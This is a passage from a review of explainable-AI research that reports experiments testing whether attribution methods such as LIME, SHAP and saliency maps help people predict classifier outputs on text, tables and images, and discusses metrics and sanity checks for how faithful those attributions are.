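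After each guess, participants had up to three minutes to edit the review to make the model less confident in its label. They could rephrase the review but not change what it reported about the stay. During the 20 training reviews, most groups saw highlights on the words with the highest attribution scores, and both the highlights and the model's confidence updated as they typed. The ten test reviews had no highlights. Two comparison groups did the same tasks but never saw highlights. Participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the model's outputs for about 225 different texts.

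Five of the groups worked with BERT, a neural network for processing text, and the other two with a linear model that gives each word a fixed weight. Arora and colleagues also trained a second linear model to imitate BERT, using BERT's outputs for 13,700 other hotel reviews. One BERT group saw highlights based on this second model's weights. Another saw the same highlights and a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each label.

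| Model and explanation | Outputs guessed correctly | Test reviews whose label people flipped by editing |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, no highlights | 53.1% | 15.0% |
| Linear model, its own weights | 54.5% | 16.0% |
| BERT, no highlights | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| BERT, the imitator's weights | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| BERT, the imitator's weights and word list | 55.7% | 31.6% |

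None of the explanations clearly improved participants' guesses. LIME's estimated effect was zero, with an interval from −5.5 to 5.4 points. This is stronger evidence against a large benefit on text than Hase and Bansal's result, which did not rule out a gain of ten points. Participants guessed on each review before seeing its highlights, so the explanations could not reveal the answer.

The guesses were poor overall. People can tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones only about 60% of the time, while BERT is right about 90% of the time. Someone who ignored BERT and judged each review with 60% accuracy would match its output about 58% of the time, if their mistakes were unrelated to BERT's. So participants may have learned very little about what BERT does, even after testing hundreds of texts.

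Arora and colleagues argue that guessing is too hard a test because people have to work out how all the words combine, whereas editing a review only requires knowing a few words that matter. Editing did reveal differences between the explanations. People who had the word list during training later flipped the model's prediction on 32% of the test reviews, compared with 12% for people without explanations. LIME and integrated gradients made no clear difference once the highlights were removed, although integrated gradients had helped during training.

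The linear model's weights also helped mainly while people could see them. During training, people with highlights flipped 37% of its labels, compared with 8% for people without them. On the test reviews, the two groups were almost equal. Those who had trained with highlights lowered the model's confidence by about three points more, but the evidence is borderline. Arora and colleagues call the difference significant at the 5% level in their text but only at the 10% level in their results table.

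These failures occurred even though people paid attention to the highlights. The most strongly highlighted fifth of the words received between a third and a half of all edits, compared with the 20% expected if people had ignored the highlights. But editing the words that LIME highlighted lowered BERT's confidence less than editing the words highlighted by integrated gradients or the imitator.

### Testing LIME and SHAP on other tables

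LIME's gain on income records came from only a few people, so it matters whether other experiments find the same. The CoAX experiment also used income records, along with data on wines and forests, and each case had five columns. Its 335 participants trained on ten cases, then made predictions for others, both with and without explanations on screen. The table leaves out a group that saw only how important each feature was, not the direction of its effect.

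| Data and method | Never saw explanations | Trained with signed scores, tested without them | Signed scores visible in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes, LIME | 68% | 80% | 86% |
| Wines, LIME | 61% | 67% | 84% |
| Forests, SHAP | 58% | 57% | 95% |

The middle column shows what people had learned. On income records, people trained with LIME scores did 11 points better than people who never saw explanations. Hase and Bansal measured almost exactly the same gain with the same method and the same source of income data. However, the 11-point difference here was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference for wines or forests.

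Rawshan and colleagues write that people who trained with explanations significantly outperformed those who never had them, but that the pattern varied between datasets. Their detailed comparisons support this in only one case, where people who trained on wines with unsigned importance scores got 69% right, compared with 61% for those without explanations. However, the groups without explanations had only about 16 members each, judging by how the researchers assigned people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

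*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) compared LIME and SHAP directly. In the study, 46 people with data science experience predicted whether a neural network would classify homes in Boston as low, medium or high in price. Of these, 24 received LIME explanations and 22 received SHAP explanations. The researchers renamed the five columns F1 to F5 because people in a trial run had relied on their own ideas about how crime or pollution affects prices.

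Participants studied one home from each of the three price classes, with an explanation of the network's output, and then predicted its output for two more homes, both of which it had misclassified. People with LIME correctly predicted the output 42% of the time and people with SHAP 34%, while random guessing would be right a third of the time. Neither this difference nor the difference in their overall scores was significant. Many people with SHAP gave the home's true price class instead, a habit that balanced cases are meant to expose.

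The researchers then added explanations of homes near the boundary between classes, including some that the network had misclassified. When participants predicted the same two homes again, accuracy rose to 65% with LIME and 52% with SHAP. LIME now had a significant advantage on a score that covered several questions about each home.

Jalali and colleagues recommend showing people such borderline cases. The advice is sensible, but the experiment doesn't show that the attribution scores caused the improvement. Participants may have improved because they were answering the same questions a second time and had seen more examples of what the network does. No group saw the extra homes without explanations, so the experiment can compare LIME with SHAP but doesn't show whether either is better than no explanation.

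In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a judge standing in for the user predicted whether changes to the most influential columns would make a forecast higher, lower or about the same. The judge was right 53% of the time with SHAP scores alone and 58% with a written explanation added, a difference that could easily be chance. Both figures beat the 33% expected from random guessing, but always answering "higher" would have scored 47%. This test, too, can't measure how much the SHAP scores helped, because the judge always had them.

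### When people can see the exact weights

Attribution scores leave out information that people need, so people could predict poorly either because they lack that information or because they struggle to use what they have. An experimenter can separate these two causes by using a linear model and showing people the whole formula.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this in their experiments on apartment prices. In the first, they randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups each used one of the four versions of the model (two features or eight, with weights visible or hidden), and the fifth had no model and only estimated prices. People in the four model groups practiced on 10 apartments and then predicted the model's output for 12 others. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the groups that had been shown the weights could still see them while predicting.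 The researchers measured the difference in dollars between each prediction and the model's output.

The group that saw the two-feature model's weights had a statistically significant lead (p < 0.001). The model's formula was simple enough for mental arithmetic, with each bathroom adding $350,000 and each square foot $1,000. In a pilot for a later experiment, people who had seen these weights apparently memorized the formula, since their price estimates were closer to the model's before they saw its output.

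The group that could see all eight weights made the worst predictions of the four, worse even than people who had seen only examples of the model's outputs, although the weights were enough to calculate every answer exactly. A second experiment with 750 people, in which the researchers cut prices to a tenth to match typical American homes, gave the same results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not plan this comparison in advance, but finding the same result twice makes a fluke unlikely. They suspect that too much information overwhelmed people. Some weights were also puzzling. For example, the model lowered its estimate for each additional room, which offset the effect of related features.

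These participants had a formula that held for every apartment. Someone with LIME or SHAP scores has to infer such a formula from a few examples and then do the same arithmetic. Even a perfectly correct attribution with too many parts could therefore leave people unable to predict the model's output.

A linear formula also has to suit the model it describes. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people predict the outputs of neural networks that classified wines and mushrooms from six columns of data. Participants saw the weights of a linear model, the yes-or-no questions of a decision tree, or a mixture of the two. Both kinds of explanation matched the network's output in 90% of the test cases.

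For wines, people who had learned the weights got 72% right when the explanation was hidden, and those who had learned the tree got 64%. The tree did better for mushrooms, where people who could see the explanation got 79% right with the tree and 66% with the weights. Rawshan and colleagues attribute this partly to the mushroom data being less linear, meaning the effects of features don't simply add up, and partly to the mushroom tree being slightly smaller. Everyone in the experiment saw some kind of explanation, so these results don't show whether weights are better than examples alone.

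Participants also tried counterfactual simulation in its original form, changing one feature to get a different output. With wines, they succeeded 44% of the time after learning the weights and 27% after learning the tree. The same groups were much more accurate in forward simulation, although guessing alone would give 50% accuracy there.

### Why tables may favour attributions

LIME seems to help more with tables than with text, and none of these experiments shows which of several plausible explanations is right. High initial accuracy on text isn't the reason, since Hase and Bansal's participants started out less accurate at predicting the model on movie reviews than on income records.

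Every row in a table has the same columns, so if LIME gives education a large score in several income records, people can check education in the next one. Two reviews, however, may share no important words. After 16 explained reviews, a participant might know that "funny" counted in favour of one and "cynical" against another, and then have to predict a review that contains neither word. The success of Arora and colleagues' word list is consistent with this, because a general list can apply to reviews that people have never seen. However, the list helped people edit reviews but did not help them guess the labels.

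LIME's scores for text also reflect the effect of removing words, whereas Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test replaced them. One review said a film "pretty much sucks" but has a funny moment or two. LIME gave positive scores to "funny" and "moment" and a negative score to "sucks". The altered version kept "funny" and "moment" but replaced "sucks" with "bothers", so people could reasonably expect the same output. Three of six answers were correct before people saw the explanations, and five of six were correct with LIME or Prototype.

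In another review, a film "rich with human events" became "vibrant with devoid events", "bittersweet" became "teary", and the output flipped from positive to negative. LIME had given every word it listed a tiny score, so readers couldn't tell from the explanation that these changes would matter, and it had no scores for the new words. Across all the methods, only seven of 13 answers were correct. The odd wording was typical, because software chose the replacements. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that many of their altered reviews don't read like human writing. Altered income records may also be unrealistic, but a different age or level of education is still easy to understand.

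Single-word scores also can't show how words change each other's meaning. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested this by having four language models predict another model's decisions about short notes. Those decisions followed planted rules, some of which required two trigger words together and others only one of them. With single-word SHAP scores, the predictors confused the two kinds of rule, just as a reader of Shapley values can't tell an AND from an average. Adding scores for pairs of words raised one predictor's accuracy from 80% to 98% and another's from 75% to 96%. A third improved only slightly and the fourth not at all, so some readers may not benefit even when the explanation contains the missing information.

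Interactions can occur in tables too, as in the mushroom data, and tables don't always favour attributions. In the CoAX experiment, people trained with scores had an 11-point advantage on income records but none on forests. The explanation method differed as well as the data, so it is unclear which caused the difference. People may find it easier to remember scores that fit what they already know. Most people expect education and capital gains to go with a high income, but few know how shade on a hillside relates to the type of forest. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the income columns meaningless names, as Jalali and colleagues did with homes, and checking whether LIME still helps.

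## Prediction tests with images

Pixels have no fixed meaning, unlike the columns of a table. The same pixel may show a horse's leg in one photograph and sky in another, so people looking at saliency maps have to work out for themselves what the highlighted areas have in common.

### What a saliency map leaves out

A saliency map shows where in an image the evidence for an output lies, but not which properties of that area mattered. If a map highlights a dog's ears, the network may have responded to their shape, their colour or the texture of the fur, and these possibilities lead to different predictions for the next dog. Many maps, including plain gradient maps, also don't show whether the highlighted area counted for or against a label. Some methods mark evidence for the label in red and evidence against it in blue, but even these maps don't show how the output would change if the red area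 looked different.

People can sometimes work out which feature a network relies on by comparing maps. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that correctly detected a train in one picture and wrongly detected one in another. Both maps highlighted lines near the bottom of the picture, which were rails in the first and only looked like rails in the second. Someone who saw both might guess that the network relies on rails. It is harder to identify the effects of contrast and lighting this way, because they belong to the whole picture rather than to particular pixels, or the effect of a missing feature, because it has no location. When the network overlooked an animal, the map usually highlighted very little.

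### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online to test whether maps help people learn how a network classifies images. They used three scenarios with two categories each. One network told huskies from wolves by relying on the background, such as snow or grass, because its training photographs were biased. Another sorted leaves into two plant families. The researchers chose families that people can't tell apart by the leaf's overall shape, so participants had to find finer cues such as the veins or the edge. The third, a standard classifier of everyday images, often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

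Participants studied five images with the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images. They did this three times, with new examples each time. Maps appeared only on the examples, so they could not reveal the answers. The latest five examples stayed available during the test so that participants didn't have to memorize them. In the wolf and fox scenarios, the network had misclassified half of the images, so a participant who always named the real animal would score only about 50%.

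Each person saw maps from one of six methods, no maps, or control maps. The control maps highlighted whatever stands out visually in a picture, and software drew them without using the network. The researchers included them to check whether any heatmap would improve predictions just by making people pay more attention. After the researchers removed careless participants, about 30 people remained in each group, or 723 in total.

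The six methods included plain gradients and integrated gradients. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image, and Gradient × Input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how much the score falls. Grad-CAM produces a coarse heatmap from one of the network's last layers.

Colin and colleagues measured usefulness by dividing the accuracy of people who had studied $K$ examples with maps by the accuracy of people who had studied the same examples without them:

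$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{P(\text{correct prediction after } K \text{ examples with maps})}{P(\text{correct prediction after } K \text{ examples without maps})}$$

They then combined the three tests into one Utility score, which is close to the average of the three ratios. A score of 1 means the maps made no difference. The table gives average accuracy over the three tests, with the Utility score in brackets. Asterisks mark the methods that did significantly better than no maps.

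| | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No maps | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Control maps | 59% (0.95) | 77% (1.02) | 56% (0.94) |
| Plain gradient | 66% (1.06) | 85% (1.13)* | 60% (1.00) |
| Integrated gradients | 71% (1.15) | 83% (1.11)* | 59% (0.98) |
| SmoothGrad | 74% (1.20)* | 85% (1.13)* | 56% (0.93) |
| Grad-CAM | 82% (1.34)* | 83% (1.10) | 54% (0.90) |
| Occlusion | 75% (1.22)* | 83% (1.10) | 55% (0.92) |
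| Gradient × Input | 66% (1.06) | 80% (1.05) | 57% (0.95) |

In a well-controlled test, Grad-CAM raised the accuracy of people's predictions by 21 points for wolves and huskies, far more than any gain in the experiments with text. The three best methods added 8 to 10 points for leaves. No method improved predictions for foxes.

The control maps did not improve predictions much in any of the tests, so extra attention probably doesn't explain the gains. Colin and colleagues also conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The averages are consistent with this for wolves and foxes, but on leaves, people with control maps did slightly better than people without maps.

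No method was best throughout. Plain gradients helped people little with the wolf images but were among the best methods for the leaf images. Colin and colleagues suspect that this depends on the size of the image area the system relies on. Grad-CAM and Occlusion highlight large areas, which suits a snowy background but blurs the veins of a leaf. Plain gradients pick out fine detail but show a large area as scattered specks.

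### Why the maps did not help with foxes

Colin and colleagues propose that attribution maps fail when people need to know what the network responded to as well as where. Snow and grass look so different that highlighting the background is almost enough to reveal the rule. A kit fox's ears and a red fox's ears look much more alike, so people who see the ears highlighted still have to work out what about them the network responded to.

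To check this, the researchers cut out the most highlighted patches for the two categories in each scenario and used software to estimate how similar they would look to a person. Averaged over the six methods, similarity was 0.29 for wolves and huskies, 0.34 for leaves and 0.39 for foxes. The maps helped most with wolves and huskies, whose patches were the least similar.

The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from three scenarios that also differ in the network, the subject and how well people did without maps. Colin and colleagues also suggest that maps may stop helping above some threshold of similarity, but their figures are evidence against a simple threshold. With integrated gradients, the leaf patches scored 0.411, slightly higher than the fox patches scored with any method, yet integrated gradients significantly improved predictions about leaves.

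*CRAFT* (2022) used the same three scenarios to test explanations that identify visual concepts the network uses and show examples of them. These explanations supply some of the information that saliency maps lack about what the network is responding to. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 experiments and interviews with saliency maps, reports that ordinary maps again failed to help with foxes. The concept explanations were better than maps at exposing a bias. This is encouraging for concept explanations but weak support for Colin and colleagues' account, because showing the location should already be enough to expose a biased background.

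### Learning from outputs alone

People can learn a lot about a model by seeing what it does, even without an explanation. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) studied a model that answers questions about pictures, such as "What color is the umbrella?" Each of their 280 online workers saw one question paired with 100 pictures, 50 for training and 50 for testing. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. After each training prediction, some workers were shown what the model had done.

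| | Will the model be right? | What will it answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple guessing rule | 58% | 31% |
| Workers without feedback | 63% | 21% |
| Workers with feedback | 76% | 51% |

The guessing rule in the left column is to predict that the model is always right, and the rule in the right column is to predict its most common answer to that question. Workers who got feedback easily beat both rules. They learned, for instance, that the model usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed, and that it answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime".

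The researchers then added explanations: Grad-CAM maps, maps of the model's attention to parts of the picture and words in the question, or bars showing its confidence in its top five answers. None made a significant difference, whether workers also had feedback, had only the explanations, or saw the explanations in training but not in the test. Each version had few workers, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed, but it would have been much smaller than the benefit of feedback.

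The maps did contain some relevant information. A small neural network predicted the model's failures with 65% accuracy when given the question and the picture, and with 73% accuracy when Grad-CAM maps replaced the picture. But the network had trained on many more examples than the workers saw. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to imagine patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

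Some patterns in this model's answers would be hard to find on any attribution map. When asked about the colour of a small object, the model sometimes gave the dominant colour of the whole scene, which has no particular location.

Alqaraawi and colleagues found a small benefit from saliency maps. Their 64 participants, all with a technical background, predicted whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 pictures. For each picture, they could look at 12 similar examples with the network's outputs, including six where it had missed the animal or reported one that wasn't there. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for the examples, but not for the picture they were asked about. Participants who saw the maps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045).

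Both groups would have done better by always predicting that the network would report the animal. This would have scored 71%, because the network reported the animal in ten of the 14 pictures, four of them wrongly. Participants did poorly because they trusted the network too much, expecting it to be right about 67% of the time when it was right in only six of the 14 pictures. The maps seem to have helped mostly with animals that the network overlooked. People with maps correctly predicted 44% of these cases, compared with 37% for all participants, but the experiment was not designed to compare types of error.

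The maps had a much clearer effect on what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network used, 84% of the features named by people with maps were ones a map could highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 55% for people without maps. People without maps mentioned colour and background more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps may draw attention away from such properties, which can matter just as much.

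### When the map for the test image is visible

In most of the experiments so far, people could not see the explanation during the test. *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020) found that showing people a map of the test image itself made them worse at the task, even though such a map can leak the answer.

Shen and Huang showed online workers a picture that a network had misclassified, together with its correct label, and asked them to pick the network's wrong label from five options. Some workers also saw five maps of the picture. Three showed only the most important 20%, 40% or 50% of the image, and the others came from Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad. In the first experiment, accuracy was 73% with maps and 81% without. Most workers had taken part in both conditions, which used different pictures, so Shen and Huang ran a stricter experiment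 with separate workers and the same 200 new pictures in both conditions. Accuracy was 63% with maps and 73% without. In total, 150 workers gave 3,800 answers across the two experiments.

Workers did well without maps because the question was fairly easy. The four incorrect options were random picks from about a thousand categories, so the network's label was often the only one that resembled anything in the picture. Workers could find it without knowing anything about the network, and five unfamiliar heatmaps may have distracted them. The experiments show that maps can interfere with a sensible guess. Workers received no training, so the results don't establish whether people would learn from maps over many examples.

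*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 people each, some of which tested output prediction. In these tests, participants saw a photograph with four heatmaps, each showing the evidence for a different category, and picked the category they thought the network had predicted. The researchers hid the category names so that participants had to rely on the maps and couldn't guess from the labels. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

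| | Network was right | Network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 69% | 54% |
| Birds, BagNet | 50% | 30% |
| Everyday images, Grad-CAM | 48% | 36% |
| Everyday images, BagNet | 47% | 34% |

The most surprising results are for BagNet, a network that adds up the values in each category's heatmap and picks the category with the highest total. To predict its choice, people only had to find which of four maps had the most red and the least blue. They often chose a different one, presumably because the maps for the leading categories looked alike. If people can't tell which map is strongest, they will struggle to learn anything subtler from the maps.

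These accuracies cannot be compared with those of Colin and colleagues. Kim and colleagues did not test a group without maps, because that group could only have guessed, and their task measures how well people read maps rather than what they have learned about the network.

In a small pilot from November 2026, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (*Keeping Parts Honest*) gave 33 people a similar task, choosing among four explanations for a photograph of a bird. People chose the explanation for the model's prediction 38% of the time with Grad-CAM and 52% of the time with the researchers' own method. That method gives the percentage that each body part contributed and shows the matching part of a bird from the predicted species for visual comparison. The difference fits the idea that maps lack the "what", but the evidence is weak. Participants were trying to find the true species rather than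 the model's prediction, the explanations came from different models, and the researchers report no significance test for this measure.

### People with machine-learning experience

Most of the participants in these experiments were laypeople, and engineers might find saliency maps more useful. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) recruited 43 people with some machine-learning experience and gave them two tasks that developers face, both involving networks trained to detect trains and buses.

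In one task, a form of counterfactual simulation, participants saw a picture, the network's output and a copy of the picture with a large blurred rectangle, and predicted whether the blur would change the output. In the other task, they chose which of two networks was more likely to classify a picture correctly. One network had learned from mislabelled pictures and mostly detected cars, vans and trucks. Participants studied 32 examples before each task.

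Besides SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, the researchers tested artificial "oracle" maps, which they drew by simple rules to make the answer as easy as possible to find. When the task was to choose between networks, the difference between the two oracle maps always indicated the right answer.

| | Blur: maps in training only | Blur: maps throughout | Choice: maps in training only | Choice: maps throughout |
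|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 65% | 63% | 80% | 49% |
| Grad-CAM | 63% | 58% | 69% | 67% |
| Oracle | 54% | 68% | 72% | 76% |

People without maps got 57% right in the blur task and 68% in the choice between networks. No other group differed significantly from them after correction for multiple comparisons. The group that came closest to a significant difference had SmoothGrad maps throughout and chose the better network only 49% of the time (p = 0.010, against a corrected threshold of 0.0083).

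With about six people per group and margins of error of roughly ten points either way, the experiment could easily have missed a gain as large as the one for leaves. It is better evidence that people need to be told how to read even helpful maps. Participants did not know the rules behind the oracle maps and interpreted them in very different ways. They were right only 76% of the time, even though the maps contained the answer.

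Maps may also have kept people from noticing a useful pattern in the blur task. If the network had found no train or bus in the original picture, blurring didn't change its output. Of the people without maps, 83% described this pattern, compared with 13% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. One person with Grad-CAM maps thought the network was looking for streaks of similar colour.

### Does the location have to give away the rule?

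One explanation for these mixed results is that maps help when the location of the evidence shows which rule the model uses. The wolf scenario and Müller's review both fit this explanation well. Of the 47 studies in the review that compared maps with no explanation, 55% found a benefit in at least one comparison, 30% found a negative effect in at least one, and 70% found no effect in at least one. (Many studies reported more than one result.) Benefits were most consistent when people had to find a bug or bias, which often means noticing that a network relies on the wrong part of the picture.

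The leaf scenario suggests that highlights help when people can see the relevant difference once they know where to look. A highlight on the edge of a leaf doesn't show whether the network responds to smooth or jagged edges, but people can compare several leaves and see which kind of edge goes with which output. With foxes, they may look in the right place and still not see the difference.

Shen and Huang sorted the network's errors by likely cause, which allows a harder test. The table shows accuracy without maps and then with them, and asterisks mark significant differences.

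| Likely cause of the wrong label | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Network labelled a different object in the picture | 77% → 83% | 71% → 74% |
| Network relied on part of the object | 76% → 77% | 52% → 57% |
| Object looks like something else | 87% → 71%* | 84% → 66%* |
| Network relied on the background | 75% → 54%* | 59% → 41%* |

When the network labelled a different object, a map highlighting that object nearly reveals the answer. Accuracy rose only slightly in these cases, and the increase could be due to chance. When the object looked like something else, location helped little and the maps lowered accuracy, as expected under the explanation.

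On background errors, the maps lowered people's scores by about 20 points, whereas a highlighted background had helped people greatly with wolves and huskies. Each condition had only 12 to 18 such pictures, but the result was similar in both experiments. People may have done better in the wolf scenario because they first studied examples that paired each map with one of two outputs, so they could learn that snow went with one animal and grass with the other. Shen and Huang's workers had no examples, and a highlighted patch of bathroom isn't enough to tell someone that the network's label was "shower curtain". Workers without maps may have done better because they looked at the whole room.

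So location seems to help when people can connect it to an output, which requires examples, few possible outputs and a difference they can see. This explanation came after the results, so it needs a direct test. Researchers could give Shen and Huang's task to people who had first studied maps paired with the network's labels. If the explanation is right, the loss on background errors should shrink or become a gain.

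### Automatic scores and human accuracy

Researchers usually compare attribution methods with automatic scores, which are much cheaper than experiments with people. A common one, Deletion, removes pixels step by step, starting with the most highlighted, and measures how quickly the network's score for its predicted category falls. A fast fall suggests that the network used the highlighted pixels.

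Colin and colleagues found that Deletion scores were a poor predictor of which maps helped people. In the wolf and leaf scenarios, some of the methods with the best Deletion scores were among the least useful. Two other scores of the same kind, Insertion and μFidelity, predicted usefulness no better. Simplicity predicted it somewhat better, but only in the wolf scenario, where maps that compressed into smaller files tended to be more useful.

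Kim and colleagues tested a different kind of score, one that measures how well a heatmap lines up with the object in the picture. This score had almost no correlation with people's confidence in the network's predictions. That is less surprising, because a correct heatmap for the biased wolf classifier should highlight the snow instead of the wolf, and would therefore score badly.

Colin and colleagues call the results for Deletion alarming because scores like it guide much of the field's work. But they compared only six methods in each scenario, and Deletion favours attribution methods that internally use the same replacement for removed pixels as it does. A weak link between Deletion and human accuracy could therefore mean either that a heatmap's correctness matters little to how well people predict the AI, or that Deletion measures correctness badly. Baer and colleagues avoided this ambiguity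 by simulating the AI, which let them set exactly how correct each heatmap was.

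## Whether more correct attributions lead to better predictions

People may predict a model's output poorly from attribution scores because the scores are wrong. A score is wrong if it doesn't match what drives the model's output, and researchers call the degree of match correctness, faithfulness or fidelity. If low correctness explains the weak results, better attribution methods should lead to better predictions. Testing this requires measuring correctness, which is hard because nobody knows exactly what drives the output of a large neural network.

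### Measuring correctness by removing features

Most measures, like Deletion, remove parts of the input and record how the output changes. Insertion instead starts from a blurred or blank image, restores the most highlighted pixels first, and records how quickly the network's score rises.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares two similar measures for text. Both start from a few words that an explanation marks as important. Sufficiency is the drop in output when the model is given only those words, so a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those words are removed, so a large drop is good. The paper shows that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

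For example, suppose a model estimates the chance that a very short film review is positive.

| Words the model sees | Estimated chance of "positive" |
|---|---|
| "Not bad, great" (the full review) | 95% |
| "great" | 95% |
| "not bad" | 85% |
| "not great" | 10% |
| "bad" | 5% |

One explanation marks "great" as important and another marks "bad". The first scores better on sufficiency, because the estimate stays at 95% when the model is given only "great". The second scores better on comprehensiveness, because removing "bad" leaves "not great" and the estimate falls to 10%. Both results are accurate, since "great" is enough for a positive label and the label for the full review depends on "bad". Shanklin and colleagues argue that such measures disagree because they test different claims about the model, so anyone choosing between them has to decide which claim the explanation is meant to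 express.

A third measure, infidelity, comes closest to counterfactual simulation. It treats the attribution scores $\phi$ as a forecast of how much the output will fall when software subtracts an amount $I$ from the features, and averages the squared error over many such changes:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathrm{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi\cdot I-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The result depends on which changes the software tests. For the AND model $f=x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5, and the gradient is 1 and 1. Switching off either feature lowers the output by 1. The gradient predicts this exactly, so its infidelity (mean squared prediction error) is 0, while the Shapley values predict a fall of 0.5 and have an infidelity of 0.25. If the software also switches off both features together in a third of its trials, the Shapley values correctly predict a fall of 1 in those trials,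 but the gradient predicts a fall of 2. The gradient's infidelity then rises to 0.33 and the Shapley values' infidelity falls to 0.17, which reverses the ranking.

Rankings also depend on what replaces the removed features. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) computed Deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs. The ranking changed with the choice of replacement, such as black pixels, random noise or a local average. They proved that this happens even for a linear model. Setting a pixel to zero removes its weight times its value from the model's output, so methods that score pixels by that product, including Gradient × Input and integrated gradients, get the best possible Deletion score. If random noise is added to the pixel instead, the effect depends only on the weight, and plain gradients and SmoothGrad score best.

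Every common replacement that Picard and colleagues tested either removed information poorly or produced images unlike those the network had trained on. With such images, the output may fall because the image is unusual rather than because the network has lost evidence it was using. Insertion gave steadier rankings than Deletion, but 80% of the Insertion score came from these unusual images.

Deletion can also fail to separate good maps from meaningless ones. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022), where lower Deletion scores are better, a random map scored 0.13, SmoothGrad 0.08, and the paper's own two maps 0.13 and 0.21. The random map was clearly the worst on Insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that Deletion also favours maps with small, sharp highlights, while a method with more spread-out maps did very well on Insertion.

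*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) used reliability statistics from psychological testing to check whether measures of attribution correctness give consistent results. According to Sarpong and Commey's summary of the results, the attribution method that one measure ranks highest is often the one that another ranks lowest.

### Measuring overlap with a known location

Researchers can instead check whether a map highlights the right place. The pointing game, for example, counts a map as correct if its brightest point falls inside a box people drew around the object. But as *AttributionLab* (2023) points out, a map can pass this test and still be wrong, because the network may rely on something other than the object, as the wolf classifier relied on snow.

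Planting a known cause avoids this problem. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) gave film reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A model that got over 97% of the labels right must have been using the articles, since nothing else was related to the label. Attention weights are numbers inside some text models that people often read as attribution scores. In this test, the articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, so the weights barely reflected the only evidence available.

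### Maps that barely depend on the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the correct attribution. A network's weights store what it has learned, so a map that explains the network should change if those weights are replaced with random numbers. The researchers replaced the weights layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and compared the maps before and after.

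The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Those from Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as it works back through the network, hardly changed, even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using any network. Someone may find such a map convincing because it traces the bird neatly, even though a network that had learned nothing would have produced almost the same map.

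Maps from integrated gradients and Gradient × Input still showed the bird's outline after several layers had been randomized, partly because both methods multiply by the pixel values, which carry the picture's shapes into the map. But the signs of the scores were scrambled almost immediately. A viewer who sees only the size of each pixel's score, and not its sign, could miss this change.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels, so it had to memorize its training images and could not learn a real connection between image and label. Guided Backprop maps for handwritten digits still highlighted most of the digit.

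Later work qualified these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that they depend on the method used to randomize the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that they also depend on the images. On pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backprop highlighted the right object and passed. Failing the original test is therefore evidence against a method, but it doesn't prove that the method's maps are always useless. Passing doesn't show that the maps are correct, since a map can change with the weights and still be wrong.

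### When methods disagree

People who use several attribution methods often get conflicting answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often run into disagreements between explanations of the same output. One recalled a refused loan where a past bankruptcy pushed the decision towards refusal in one explanation and towards approval in another.

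The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For news articles, they compared the 11 highest-scored words from each pair of methods and counted how many appeared in the same position on both lists. For most pairs, the share was below 10%. For images, agreement depended on the size of the parts being scored. LIME and a version of SHAP scored whole patches of each picture and ranked them very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001.

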